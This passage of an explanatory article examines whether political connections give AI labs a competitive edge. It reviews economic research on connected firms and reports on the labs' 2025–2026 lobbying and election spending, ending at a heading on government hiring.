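# Political connections as a competitive advantage for AI labs, and the risks to oversight

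## What political connections are and how economists measure them

A political connection is a tie between a firm and people in power. It can come from the firm's owners, directors or hires, from donations and lobbying, or simply from acquaintance. Economists have studied these ties for decades, in places as different as Suharto's Indonesia and the US Congress, because connected firms often seem to get more from government than their rivals do. Governments now buy advanced AI systems, help finance them and write rules for them, which raises the question of whether an AI lab can stay ahead because of its connections rather than its products.

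The most relevant companies are the frontier labs, which train some of the most capable AI models. The main American ones are OpenAI (which makes ChatGPT), Anthropic (Claude), Google DeepMind (Gemini), and xAI (Grok), which Elon Musk founded. Meta also trains large models.

Investors call an advantage a moat if rivals cannot quickly copy it and it keeps a firm's profits above the competitive level for years. Those extra profits are a kind of rent, which in economics means income above the amount needed to keep a resource in its present use. A firm can earn rent by inventing something useful. Economists use the term rent-seeking for spending money to get rent from the state, such as through a subsidy or a licence that shuts others out. Regulatory capture is a wider condition in which rules or their enforcement serve the regulated firms against the public interest. An industry can capture its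 regulator without any one company gaining a moat, because a rule that keeps newcomers out protects all the incumbents.

A political tie gives a firm a competitive advantage only if it benefits the firm, is hard for rivals to copy, and lasts. Many ties don't meet all three conditions. US law lets a corporate political action committee (PAC), a fund through which a company's staff give to politicians, donate at most $10,000 to a candidate's campaign per election cycle, and a rival's PAC can donate the same amount. *Valuing Changes in Political Networks* (Akey 2013) found 24 cases in just 13 elections of a company giving to both the winner and the loser. A founder's old friendship with a president is much harder to copy, but it loses most of its value when the president leaves office.

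### Connection, argument, salesmanship and bribery

Lobbying and political connection overlap but are not the same. A lobbyist may bring an official a good argument, such as evidence that a draft rule would not work. Any firm with the same facts could make the same case, and an official who accepts it may be serving the public well. Connection is the part of the outcome that depends on who is speaking. Lobbyists usually bring both arguments and connections to the same meeting, so the effects are hard to separate in data. Akey, Gupta and Lewellen (2025) point out in *Politics and Finance*, a review of a quarter-century of research, that whether lobbyists mainly inform policymakers or mainly capture them is a separate research question.

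A company may also win public contracts because it is good at selling to governments. It knows the procurement rules, employs people with security clearances and can wait out a two-year tender. Competitors can acquire these abilities with time and money. Skill is harder to separate from connections when people move between government posts and the firms those posts oversee or buy from, which is known as the revolving door. A former procurement officer brings a new employer both skill and contacts, and outsiders can't easily tell which one the employer is paying for.

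Bribery is the crime of exchanging something valuable for a particular official act. *Political Influence and Government Investment* (Brogaard, Denes and Duchin, 2016) recounts the case of Randy "Duke" Cunningham, a California congressman who took campaign contributions and a 42-foot yacht from the defence contractor MZM in return for contracts. Prosecutors showed the court a "bribe menu" he had handwritten on congressional stationery. Most research on political connections studies legal ties instead, partly because they appear in public records.

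### Who counts as connected

Mara Faccio's *Politically Connected Firms* (2006), a study of 47 countries, set out an influential definition. A company is connected if a top officer (chief executive, president, vice-president or secretary), or anyone who controls at least 10% of its votes, is a member of parliament, a minister or a head of state, or has a close relationship with a top politician or party. An earlier draft, Faccio (2002), gives examples. BP qualified because its chief executive, Lord Browne, sat in the House of Lords. Eighteen Italian listed companies qualified through Giovanni Agnelli, a senator for life whose family held large stakes in all of them. Friendships counted only if *The Economist*, *Forbes* or *Fortune* had mentioned them. Under these rules, Faccio found that 532 of 19,884 companies were connected. They made up 2.68% of listed firms but 7.76% of the world's stock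 market value.

Researchers can check whether a company meets these rules, but the rules miss most of what American companies do to build political connections. US law bars sitting politicians from corporate boards, and the rules don't count donations, lobbying or the hiring of most former officials. A lab could employ a dozen former Pentagon officials and fund a super PAC (a committee that may spend unlimited sums on elections but may not give to candidates) and still count as unconnected.

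Researchers who study the United States therefore use different measures. Akey and colleagues list campaign contributions, lobbying bills, directors with political experience, revolving-door hires, and shared home towns or universities. Some studies count gifts to charities that later comment on proposed rules affecting the donor. Others count executives' meetings with the president.

The measured advantage of political connections depends on which kinds of tie are counted, even within a single dataset, so an average across all of them can mislead. Faccio (2007), in *The Characteristics of Politically Connected Firms*, compared firms' shares of their industry's total stock market value in their country. Firms connected through a large shareholder had a share 11.6 percentage points higher than unconnected firms, compared with only 1.9 points for firms connected through a director. The gap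 was 14 points for close relationships with top politicians and 2 points for seats in parliament.

### The problem of selection

None of those gaps shows that connections caused anything. The connected firms in Faccio's sample were about three times as large as the others, and the owner of a large company has a better chance of entering politics. A difference that existed before the connection, and did not result from it, is a selection effect. Selection can also make connected firms look worse. Their return on equity, a standard measure of profit, was 5.4 percentage points lower. Perhaps political protection made them lazy, or perhaps weak companies go looking for political help. The figure is consistent with both explanations, though Faccio leans towards the view that the connected firms were weaker to begin with.

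She tried to establish the direction of causation by looking at how long the politician had been in office, reasoning that favours accumulate over time. The market-share gap was wider for firms tied to politicians with at least ten years in office (9.3 points against 5.3), but borrowing showed no such pattern. This evidence is suggestive at best, since veteran politicians may also attach themselves to older and bigger companies.

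The same problem arises with AI. The lab with the best model will receive more invitations to the White House and more government contracts, but the invitations may not have caused the contracts. Economists have three main ways to deal with this problem.

Economists can measure the value of a connection by studying sudden events that cut it, such as a politician's unexpected death. The firm doesn't choose the timing, and its products and managers are the same the day after, so if its share price falls relative to the market, investors must have valued something the politician supplied. The first such studies looked at the death of the US senator Henry Jackson and rumours about President Suharto's health, and in both cases the connected firms lost value. But share prices reflect what investors believe about favours, not the favours themselves. The death of a powerful senator also hurts his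 whole state, including companies with no tie to him. And researchers tend to study extreme cases, so findings from Indonesia under a dictator are a poor guide to Washington. Faccio notes that in a similar test, news about Vice President Dick Cheney's health made no difference to the value of companies close to him.

**Close elections.** When a candidate wins by a hair, chance has had a large say in which donors end up with a friend in office. Researchers can compare firms that backed narrow winners with firms that backed narrow losers, a method that statisticians call a regression discontinuity. Akey applied it to 13 special elections to Congress between 1998 and 2010 in which the margin was five percentage points or less. Special elections fill seats that fall vacant mid-term, so they happen on scattered dates and little other political news muddies the share prices. The sample held 97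 firms. In its basic form the estimate comes from

$$CAR_{ij} = \alpha + f(V_j) + \beta\,Won_j + Won_j \times g(V_j) + \varepsilon_{ij}$$

Here $CAR_{ij}$ is the cumulative abnormal return of firm $i$ around the election of candidate $j$, meaning the change in its share price beyond that predicted from general market movements. $V_j$ is the candidate's margin, which is negative for a loser, and $Won_j$ equals one for a winner and zero for a loser. The functions $f$ and $g$ account for any smooth relation between margins and returns, so $\beta$ is the jump in returns at the point where defeat turns into victory.

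Akey put that jump at between 1.7% and 6.8% of a firm's value, depending on the shape of the curves, and the published version, Akey (2015), gives 3%. He ran the same test on special elections that were not close and found no jump, as expected if the method works. A $10,000 donation is unlikely to raise a large company's value by 3% on its own. Akey treats the donation as a visible sign of a bigger relationship, since firms spent about $19 on lobbying for every dollar they gave to sitting members of Congress.

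Akey's estimate rests on only thirteen elections. In *Quid Pro Quo*, published by the Cato Institute, Anthony Fowler, Haritz Garro and Jörg Spenkuch examine nearly 19,000 elections and nearly 3,000 firms over more than three decades. Shares of firms that backed narrow winners did no better than shares of firms that backed narrow losers, and the sample is large enough to rule out an average gain above 0.3% of firm value. For ordinary corporate donations, this result deserves more weight than Akey's. But 0.3% of a $100 billion company is $300 million, so a donation could still bring in more than it cost.

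A different kind of connection can have the opposite effect on a firm's value. In *Power, Scrutiny, and Congressmen's Favoritism for Friends' Firms*, Do, Lee and colleagues (2025) applied the close-election comparison to companies with a director who had attended university with a candidate. When the classmate won a seat in Congress, the company's share price fell by 1.9% after a day and 3.2% after a week, relative to companies whose classmate lost. The researchers' preferred explanation is that state politicians who move to Washington face more press scrutiny and become more careful with favours. In a companion study, firms connected to state governors in the same way gained about 4%. The loss in the congressional sample also shrank with company size and became a gain for the largest firms, which are closest in size to frontier labs.

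Studies of close elections estimate what one more legislator is worth to firms that are already politically active, but they don't measure the value of a friendship with a president or of ties built over ten years. Share prices are also of little use for studying the labs because, apart from Google and Meta, the leading American ones have little or no history of publicly traded stock. Brogaard and colleagues used federal contracts instead of share prices. For each firm, they subtracted the number of narrow losers it had backed from the number of narrow winners, and found that firms with a higher balance won more contracts.

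**Matched peers.** Some questions involve events too rare for either method. In *Political Connections and Corporate Bailouts*, Faccio, Masulis and McConnell (2006) compared 450 connected firms in 35 countries with similar unconnected firms and found that governments rescued the connected ones more often. Matching works in countries without close elections, and for ties to ministers and owners as well as legislators. But researchers can match only on what they can observe, such as size, industry and country. If a firm's national importance doesn't show in its accounts, but both attracted politicians and led the government to rescue it, the comparison will wrongly attribute the rescue to the political tie. Matching barely works for frontier labs, because there are only a handful of them and OpenAI has no comparable unconnected peer.

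### Do connections pay?

Akey and colleagues conclude from the literature that political ties generally create substantial value for shareholders. They report that connected firms get more public contracts, easier access to finance, lighter regulation and earlier knowledge of policy. But they add that ties can cost a firm heavily during political upheaval or when politicians face difficult re-election campaigns.

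That verdict is probably right about the direction of the effect but too confident about its size. The review covers mainly published work, and journals tend to prefer findings to null results. Its discussion of firm value omits the null result from the 19,000 elections. *State Ownership and Political Connections* (Tihanyi, Aguilera Vaqués and colleagues, 2019), a broader analysis, pooled 210 studies covering 139 countries and found that connections had no direct effect on financial performance, though they were associated with different choices about debt and research spending. Both conclusions can be true, since investors may value a tie that props up a badly run company, and an average over 139 countries can hide large gains in some and losses in others.

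Studies disagree about whether political spending benefits companies. Some find that companies that give more to candidates earn higher returns the following year. *Corporate Political Donations*, a study of listed companies that gave directly from corporate funds, finds that larger donations were followed by lower returns. The donors were large, slow-growing firms with spare cash and little research. Together, these findings look more like managers indulging themselves than like investment. Results are also mixed for the Supreme Court's 2010 *Citizens United* ruling, which let companies spend without limit on independent campaigning. Akey and colleagues cite one study in which politically active firms gained around the decision, one with no significant movement, and two in which such firms fared worse, with different explanations. *Campaign Finance Regulations and the Return on Investment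 from Contributions* examines a series of rulings that affected hundreds of millions of dollars in corporate giving and finds no visible response in share prices.

Evidence that money changes legislators' votes is even weaker. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2003), in *Why is There so Little Money in U.S. Politics*, reviewed nearly 40 studies and found that in three out of four tests, contributions had either no significant effect on votes or an effect in the opposite direction from the one expected. Selection is again a problem, because donors give to politicians who already agree with them. They then ran their own test on House members' votes from 1978 to 1994, scored from 0 to 100 by agreement with the US Chamber of Commerce, the business lobby. An extra $60,000 from corporate PACs was associated with a shift of at most two points, compared with more than thirty for a change in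 the party holding the seat. The effect of money disappeared when they compared each member only with his or her own earlier record.

More recent work has found links between donations and legislators' behavior. *Vote Buying in the US Congress* links narrowly passed House bills to well-timed contributions. Babenko, Fedaseyeu and Xu (2025), in *Mega-Donors and Representation of the Wealthy in the Wake of Citizens United*, use the deaths of very large donors as a source of random variation and find that legislators who depend on such donors vote more in line with the wealthy. This result concerns rich individuals rather than companies, though a lab's founder may be a rich individual who also represents a company's interests. Battaglini also uses donor deaths and finds that legislators who lose a top donor then focus on fewer policy areas, and that the size of the donor's direct gifts does not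 explain the change.

Recorded votes may be the wrong measure of political influence. Legislators can rewrite or block a bill before it reaches the floor, and neither act shows up in the voting data.

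## When a firm gains more from connections than from innovation

A company can raise its profits by making a better product or by getting better treatment from government. *Connecting to Power* (Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti, 2023) presents a model of how political ties affect competition and innovation, and tests it on records of nearly all private-sector firms in Italy. The model is simple enough to work through by hand and gives an exact condition for when a tie is profitable.

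### Why only large firms buy in

In the model, red tape adds a fraction $\tau$ to the cost of each worker. If the wage is $w$, an unconnected firm pays $(1+\tau)w$ per worker. A connected firm avoids the red tape and pays only $w$ per worker, plus a fixed price $w_p$ for the connection, such as a politician's salary.

In an early draft, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2017) write a firm's output as $q^{\alpha} l^{1-\alpha}$, where $l$ is the number of workers, $q$ is the firm's productivity and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1. Each firm hires until one more worker would cost as much as he or she brings in. Without a connection, its profit is then

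$$\pi_n = \tilde\pi_n q, \qquad \tilde\pi_n = \alpha\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{(1+\tau)w}\right]^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

and with a connection it is

$$\pi_p = \tilde\pi_p q - w_p, \qquad \tilde\pi_p = \alpha\left[\frac{1-\alpha}{w}\right]^{\frac{1-\alpha}{\alpha}}$$

The terms $\tilde\pi_n$ and $\tilde\pi_p$ are profit per unit of $q$, and $\tilde\pi_p$ is larger because $\tau$ has dropped out of it. The connection pays if $\pi_p$ exceeds $\pi_n$, which happens when

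$$q > q^* = \frac{w_p}{\tilde\pi_p - \tilde\pi_n}$$

A connection costs every firm the same, but the saving grows with $q$, so only firms above a certain size buy one.

Suppose $\alpha$ is 0.5, the wage is 1, red tape adds 25% to labour costs and a connection costs 10. Profit is then $0.25q - 10$ with a connection and $0.20q$ without one, and the two are equal at $q = 200$. A firm with $q = 100$ would earn 15 with a connection and 20 without, so it does not seek one. A firm with $q = 1{,}000$ would earn 240 with a connection, compared with 200 without.

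In this example, the connected firm also employs 56% more workers than it otherwise would and produces 25% more, so its output per worker falls by a fifth. Red tape had made labour expensive, so the firm had limited its hiring. Researchers can look for this pattern in the data, because a firm that uses its contacts to escape a burden should grow in size but not in productivity, whereas one that uses them to bring a better product to market should grow in both.

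In the example, leaving aside the cost of research, an innovation that raises $q$ by 10% is worth $0.02q$ to an unconnected firm, while a connection is worth $0.05q - 10$. The connection is worth more when $q$ is above about 333. But it can never be worth more than a 25% improvement in $q$, because the burden it removes is 25%.

### Connecting early to keep rivals out

Beyond this year's profit, the firm also has to consider entrants. In the model, entrants occasionally arrive with a product that is better than the incumbent's by some fraction $\lambda$, and customers choose whichever firm offers more quality for the price. Any improvement beats an unconnected incumbent. A connected incumbent is harder to beat because it can lower its price to $w$, while the entrant still bears the red tape and can't charge less than $(1+\tau)w$. The entrant therefore wins only if $\lambda > \tau$. With red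 tape at 25%, an entrant whose product is 20% better fails.

Some entrants may have political contacts of their own. Let $p$ be the yearly rate at which entrants with better products arrive, and $s$ the share of them that already have contacts. A connected incumbent then loses its place at the lower rate

$$\tilde p = p\,[\,s + (1-s)\Pr(\lambda > \tau)\,]$$

A firm that takes this into account buys a connection at a lower threshold,

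$$q^{**} = \frac{w_p}{\tilde\pi_p - \frac{r+\tilde p}{r+p}\,\tilde\pi_n}$$

where $r$ is the interest rate. To continue the example, suppose entrants arrive at a rate of 10% a year, a fifth of them have contacts, their improvements are spread evenly between 0 and 50%, and the interest rate is 5%. The incumbent's yearly risk of replacement falls from 10% to 6% if it connects, and the threshold falls from 200 to about 97. A firm with $q = 100$ now buys a connection that lowers its profit by 5 every year, because it can expect to survive for almost 17 years instead of 10.

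This motive exists only when there is red tape to escape and some entrants lack contacts who can remove it for them.

Incumbents do no research in the model. Whether political protection makes a market leader innovate less is therefore a question for the data.

### Evidence from Italy

Italy lets local politicians keep private jobs while in office. Akcigit and colleagues matched social security records for 1993 to 2014 with a register of about 515,000 local politicians, and added company accounts, patents and local election results. They count a firm as connected in any year when it employs at least one local politician.

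Most of these ties are to low-level politicians. According to the published *Supplement to "Connecting to Power"* (2023), 97% of the politicians with private jobs served at the municipal level and about three-quarters were ordinary councillors. About 35% did blue-collar work, and only 3% were top managers. In the 2020 revision of their working paper, Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti (2018) report that 63% of firms first became connected through someone they already employed. Many of the firms therefore didn't set out to buy a connection, which doesn't fit well with a model in which they do.

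On average 4.5% of the firms in an industry are connected, but they account for about a third of all employment (33.6% in the 2020 revision, 32% in the 2017 draft). Among firms with more than 100 workers, 45% are connected. Part of this is arithmetic, since a firm with 500 employees is likelier than a firm with five to have a councillor among them. The researchers therefore also look at politicians per 100 white-collar workers, and compare firms in the same narrow industry and region. The supplement reports how the five largest firms in each market differ from those ranked sixth or lower:

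| Rank in market | Politicians per 100 white-collar workers | Patents per 100 white-collar workers |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | +0.298 | −18.74 |
| 2 | +0.236 | −16.87 |
| 3 | +0.203 | −15.42 |
| 4 | +0.194 | −13.15 |
| 5 | +0.168 | −14.36 |

Market leaders have the most politicians and the fewest patents for their size, which Akcigit and colleagues call the leadership paradox. The patent figures need some caution because they cover only firms that filed patents, and a small firm with one patent and four office workers counts as having 25 patents per 100 office workers. Large firms would look less inventive on this measure even if politics had nothing to do with it. But the gap also appears when the researchers use intangible assets, such as software and patents on the balance sheet, instead of patent counts.

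Connected firms also last longer. In any given year they are about 8% less likely to close than unconnected firms of the same size, market share and industry. Firms that employ a mayor or another high-ranking politician are about 24% less likely to close.

Fewer new firms enter markets where more of the incumbents are connected. The researchers calculate that connections at the level seen in Italy are associated with an entry rate 38% lower than it would be without them. The supplement measures how bureaucratic an industry is by how often newspaper articles about it mention words such as "red tape" or "license". The correlation is strong in the most bureaucratic quarter of industries and about zero in the rest. It also disappears in manufacturing and in industries that export a lot, perhaps because a town council can't do much about foreign competitors.

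To test whether connections cause growth, Akcigit and colleagues compared firms that employed a member of a party that narrowly won a local election with firms that employed a member of a party that narrowly lost. The two groups had grown at similar rates beforehand. In the year after the election, employment grew 3.9 percentage points faster in the firms connected to the winning party, according to the 2020 revision. Productivity growth did not differ detectably.

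Estimates of that effect vary. Early slides by Akcigit, Baslandze and Lotti put it at 8.9 points. The published supplement reports 7.9 points when the sample leaves out firms whose winning politician departed within a year, and about 5.5 points for politicians elected for the first time. The direction looks secure because all of these estimates are positive, but part of the gap arises because firms tied to narrow losers did especially badly. The productivity estimate is also too imprecise to exclude a gain of nearly five points. Better evidence on productivity comes from the regressions on millions of firms, where connected firms' output per worker grew between 1.4 and 2.8 points more slowly each year, although those regressions can't rule out selection.

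### Do connections help firms past bad rules?

Some economists see less harm in political connections, a position known as the "greasing the wheels" view. If an office needlessly takes two years over a permit, a company that gets it in two months through a friend on the council will build sooner and hire more people. This view has support in the model, where connections raise output at any given moment because some firms escape a pointless cost.

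Akcigit and colleagues tried to weigh this benefit against the loss of competition. They estimate that the red tape that connections can remove costs Italy about 4% of its output, and that existing connections recover 1.2% of output. They compare this gain with the effect of lower entry by new firms, which account for about a third of productivity growth in Italy. A 38% fall in entry would therefore lower a growth rate of 1% a year to about 0.88%. Over the long run, at an interest rate of 5%, that is worth 3% of output, which leaves a net loss of 1.8%.

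The net loss depends almost entirely on the link between connections and entry, the study's least secure finding. Under the researchers' assumptions, the gains would outweigh the losses if the true effect on entry were less than about two-fifths of the estimate. The net loss is a reasonable guess, but the evidence for it is much weaker than the evidence that connected firms grow and survive.

The model also gives a reason to doubt the benign view without relying on those numbers. A connected firm is exempt from red tape, so a heavier burden doesn't reduce its profit. The burden also makes the firm less likely to be replaced, because entrants need a bigger improvement to beat it. A connected incumbent is therefore better off with heavy red tape than with light red tape, and has reason to oppose a reform that would reduce it for everyone, while an unconnected firm wants that reform. Over time,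 private exemptions can remove the most influential supporters of better rules.

Akcigit and colleagues also assume that the regulatory burden has no benefits. If a rule protects the public, as a limit on pollution might, a firm that escapes it shifts the harm to other people, and there may be no overall gain even in the short run.

In a study of Italian manufacturers that Akcigit and colleagues discuss, Cingano and Pinotti found a less innocent benefit. Connected firms earned extra revenue mainly because public purchasing shifted towards them. Akcigit and colleagues find that connections are most common in industries with a lot of bureaucracy, such as water supply and banking, and no more common in industries that sell a lot to the state. In computer services, only 3.4% of firms were connected.

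### When rivals bid against each other

In the Italian model a connection has a fixed price, but competition may drive the price up if all the rivals for a favour can pay. The supplement partly accounts for this by letting the politician bargain with the firm, and finds that more powerful politicians earn more. A model by the economist Gordon Tullock develops the idea much further.

In Tullock's contest, $n$ equal firms compete for a prize worth $V$, such as a licence or a large contract, and each firm's chance of winning is its share of total spending. If a firm spends $x$ and the others together spend $S$, it can expect

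$$\frac{x}{x+S}V - x$$

The firm keeps spending until the last dollar adds just one dollar to its expected winnings, which happens when $VS/(x+S)^2 = 1$. Since all the firms are alike, $S = (n-1)x$, and so

$$x = \frac{V(n-1)}{n^2}$$

With four rivals and a prize of $10 billion, each firm spends $1.875 billion, for a total of $7.5 billion, or three-quarters of the prize. Each has a one-in-four chance of winning, worth $2.5 billion, so its expected profit is only $625 million, matching the general payoff formula in *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021). The contest produces nothing, so the $7.5 billion is mostly a waste to society, unless it is paid to someone as a fee or a salary.

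Economists first thought that rivals would together spend as much as the prize was worth. *Optimal Sequential Contests* (2018) traces that idea to papers by Tullock, Anne Krueger and Richard Posner, and shows that it comes close to being right if five to ten rivals move one after another rather than all at once. Spending is lower when each extra unit of influence costs more than the last. The formula in *How Wasteful is Signaling?* (2026) implies that if the cost of influence rises with the square of the amount, the four firms together spend only $3.75 billion. In the classic contest, rivals spend the same share of a prize whatever its size. In a version analysed in *Success functions in large contests* (2024), they spend a small fraction of a small prize and can spend more than a large one is worth.

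Actual political spending is far below these sums. A corporate PAC that gave the legal maximum of $10,000 to the campaign of every member of Congress would spend about $5.4 million, or about 0.3% of $1.875 billion. Companies spend much more on lobbying than on donations, but still very little compared with the contracts, subsidies and rules at stake. Tullock pointed out this puzzle in the 1970s, and economists still disagree about why firms spend so little.

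Donations may not buy much. Ansolabehere, de Figueiredo and Snyder (2002), in a draft of the review described earlier, argue that people donate for its own sake, as a way of taking part in politics. In *Why Is There So Little Money in Politics?* they add that donations rise with people's incomes and have not grown noticeably as a share of the economy in over a century. If donations bought policy, one would expect them to have grown along with the government's budget. This view explains individual donations well, but it is less convincing for corporate lobbying, which few people do for its own sake.

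Companies may also spend little on political influence because other firms would share the benefits. A tax break for a whole industry helps every firm in it, including those that spent nothing to get it, so each is tempted to let the others pay. This doesn't apply to a contract for one company.

The rivals may also be unequal. Suppose two firms compete for the $10 billion. If they are evenly matched, each spends $2.5 billion. Now suppose one founder is an old friend of the president, so each dollar his firm spends counts nine times as much as a dollar from the other. The other firm sees little point in spending heavily, and the favoured firm doesn't need to. Each spends $0.9 billion, and the favoured firm wins nine times out of ten. Total spending has dropped by almost two-thirds, even though connections now matter far more. Low spending is therefore poor evidence that influence is small,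 especially where the important ties are friendships that firms can't buy.

Firms also pay for political connections in ways that would not appear in a record of campaign donations. In Italy, politicians working for private firms earned more than comparable colleagues, and the premium rose with their political rank.

There is less evidence on how competition between connected firms affects their gains. *Businesspeople in Elected Office* (2018), a study of Russia's regional legislatures, found that a connection to a winning politician raised a firm's revenue by 60% and its profitability by 15% over a term. The gains were markedly smaller when more businesspeople won seats at once. This fits both the contest and the Italian model, in which a connection no longer deters entrants once they are all connected.

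### Which assumptions fit AI labs

Frontier labs are well past the size at which political connections become worthwhile. Training a leading model costs so much that any company able to do it can also afford to hire lobbyists and former officials. This ordinary access may therefore give the big labs an edge over small developers, but little edge over each other.

Unlike the firms in the model, whose costs rise with each worker they hire, an AI lab spends heavily before it sells anything and can then serve each additional customer comparatively cheaply. An extra government contract therefore adds a lot to its profit, which makes political favours worth more than they are in the model. Complying with an expensive rule, such as a required test before release, is also a fixed cost, so it burdens small developers most even if no firm has political connections.

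The model treats red tape as given, which fits AI badly because governments are still writing the rules for advanced AI. A connected lab may be able to shape a rule as well as escape it. It could press for a burden that its rivals would find harder to bear, or for no burden at all. Where the rules are light, though, a lab has little to escape. In the worked example, cutting red tape from 25% to 5% raises the size at which a connection pays from 200 to 840.

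Products also change much faster in AI than in Italian water supply, but in the model the value of political protection depends more on the size of each improvement than on how often improvements come. If entrants in the worked example arrive five times as often and their improvements stay the same size, the threshold for connecting drops from 97 to 81, because protection is worth more to an incumbent that is challenged more often. If instead every entrant's product is at least 30% better, red tape of 25% stops none of them, and the threshold goes back up to 200.

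The Italian data suggest that the burden a local politician can remove is small, equivalent to a tax on labour of between 0.9% and 3.8%. An advantage of that size would not help against a rival with a much better model. But a national government can do far more than a town council. If it bars a competitor's model from public use or delays its release by months, the effect is like a very large $\tau$, which even a clearly better product may not overcome. Foreign competition also limits the advantage of connections, since the link between connections and entry disappeared in Italy's exporting industries and companies sell AI models across borders.

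The leading labs also differ from Italy's market leaders, which employed many politicians and held few patents. The labs lead because they build the most capable models, and they can afford both research and politics. While each generation of models is much better than the last, a lab probably gains more from building the next one than from any ordinary political tie. That would change if the leading models became so similar that customers hardly noticed the difference, because a small advantage from the government could then decide which lab wins.

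## How AI labs build political ties

An American company has four main legal ways to get close to people in power. It can lobby them, spend money on their elections, hire their former colleagues, or rely on its leaders' personal relationships with them. The big AI labs used all four in 2025 and 2026.

### Lobbying

A company that lobbies the federal government pays its own staff or outside firms to put its case to legislators and officials. Every quarter it must disclose how much it spent, which issues it raised and which parts of government it contacted, but not what its lobbyists said.

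OpenAI, Anthropic and Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, together spent about $7.5 million on federal lobbying in the third quarter of 2026. That was 22% more than in the previous quarter and nearly 60% more than a year earlier, according to *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists* (2026), an investigation by the watchdog group Project On Government Oversight. The three companies have spent about $37 million since the start of 2024, roughly half of it in 2026.

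Older technology companies still spend more on lobbying than AI labs do. Issue One's *Lobbying disclosures reveal Big Tech spends more than $226,000 per day* (2026) lists second-quarter spending of nearly $6 million by Meta, $5.3 million by Google's parent Alphabet, about $3 million by Microsoft, $1.97 million by Anthropic, $1.25 million by Nvidia and $1.2 million by OpenAI. Gold's *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust* (2026) reports that Meta led Big Tech again in the third quarter, with $5.9 million. But the AI companies are catching up quickly. Four years earlier, Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI had no federal lobbyists, according to Issue One, a group that campaigns against the influence of money in politics.

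Issue One's second-quarter figures for Anthropic, Nvidia and OpenAI add up to $4.4 million, while the growth rate POGO reports implies a total of about $6.1 million. POGO may be including fees that outside lobbying firms report separately.

On either count, the sums are tiny compared with the companies' revenue. Anthropic took in $16.96 billion in the third quarter, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Discloses $895.4 Billion in Commitments, $16.96 Billion Q3 Revenue* (2026). That is about $7.7 million an hour, slightly more than all three companies spent on lobbying in the whole quarter. Anthropic also made a net loss of $23.3 billion that quarter, but lobbying spending of this size is negligible compared with that too.

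Anthropic spent more on lobbying in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025, according to Axios' *Anthropic ramps up lobbying spending amid AI policy fights* (2026). Its lobbyists met members of both chambers of Congress and officials at the White House and the Commerce Department to discuss export controls, cybersecurity and AI safety standards. Members of the current Congress have introduced at least 99 bills on AI.

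Lobbyists for a lab probably have more influence through information than most lobbyists do. An official who wants to know what a new model can do in a cyberattack often has to ask the company that built it. The answer may be honest and useful, but the official has few ways to check it. Any frontier lab can offer this expertise, and the labs share some of their lobbyists. Issue One counted 324 lobbyists working for the six companies on its list, about three for every five members of Congress. About 30 of them came from outside firms that represented at least two of the six.

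### Election spending

Before the November 2026 midterm elections, AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to "dark money" groups, which don't disclose their donors, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026).

Two rival networks dominated the fight over AI rules. One of them, Leading the Future, launched in August 2025 and wants light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. Its biggest donors include Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, who gave $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife, Anna (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs' biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). By April 2026, the network said it had raised more than $140 million, according to Axios' *AI influence network takes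 shape as cash piles up* (2026).

Public First, which wants stronger safeguards, launched a few months later to oppose it. Anthropic gave $40 million in two payments to Public First's affiliate, Public First Action (Earle, 2026, *Anthropic splashes out $40M in fight over AI regulations in Congress*). Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, personally gave Public First $1 million (Sledge, 2026, *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*). Anthropic stipulated that its own money must not go towards elections. That condition may matter less than it seems, because a gift that covers a network's other work lets it spend more of its remaining money on candidates.

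Leading the Future copied a model from the cryptocurrency industry, whose super PAC Fairshake spent tens of millions of dollars on the 2024 elections. The group builds up a large fund, attacks a few opponents and supports friendly candidates in both parties. Much of its power comes from fear, because a legislator who has watched a colleague face an $8 million advertising campaign may drop a bill without the group spending any more money.

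The largest fight was over Alex Bores, a member of the New York State Assembly who co-wrote the RAISE Act, the state's AI safety law. In June 2026 he ran in the Democratic primary for a seat in Congress. According to Stan, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against him and Public First spent about $15 million for him. Sledge used federal election records to put the two networks' combined spending on Bores at $21.3 million, or 42% of the $50.7 million they spent on all the primaries. Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future beat a critic but did not defeat his position.

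As of April, AI groups had won nearly all the races they had spent money on, according to Shaw (2026) in *AI Super PACs Are Unleashing Millions to Tilt Primaries in Their Favor*. But public anger over data centres and jobs grew, and the networks became more cautious. Sledge calculated in late October that only 5% of their direct spending had gone to contested general elections.

AI super PACs spent $79 million on 68 House and Senate seats. Stan reports that the most they spent on a competitive general election was $4.8 million, in support of Darline Graham, a Republican running for the Senate in South Carolina. She lost to Democrat Annie Andrews, who had called her "Data Center Darline". Most of the Republicans whom either network backed in the closest races lost, although a general swing against the party could explain part of that. Leading the Future spent about $10 million on the general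 election, mostly on safe seats, and had just over $20 million left. Before the vote, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Reports often combine these results with those of the crypto industry, which spent far more. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) puts the two industries' total spending at $250 million, of which $170 million came from crypto. For crypto alone, Fairshake advertised a success rate of about 92%, but White found that it won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite and only 10 of 18 competitive ones. Across both industries, White found no losses in safe races, while most of the money in competitive races was spent on losing candidates.

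The labs' supporters have therefore gained little from their spending if they aimed to choose who sits in Congress. Money can't change the result in a safe seat, but it may make the winner more willing to listen. A randomised field experiment by Joshua Kalla and David Broockman (2016) found that campaign contributions make it easier to get access to congressional officials. But access is worth less than a vote, and the study of nearly 19,000 elections found no detectable gain for the average corporate donor when its candidate narrowly won. That finding may not hold for super PACs, which spend much larger sums than the donations in that study.

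### Hiring from government

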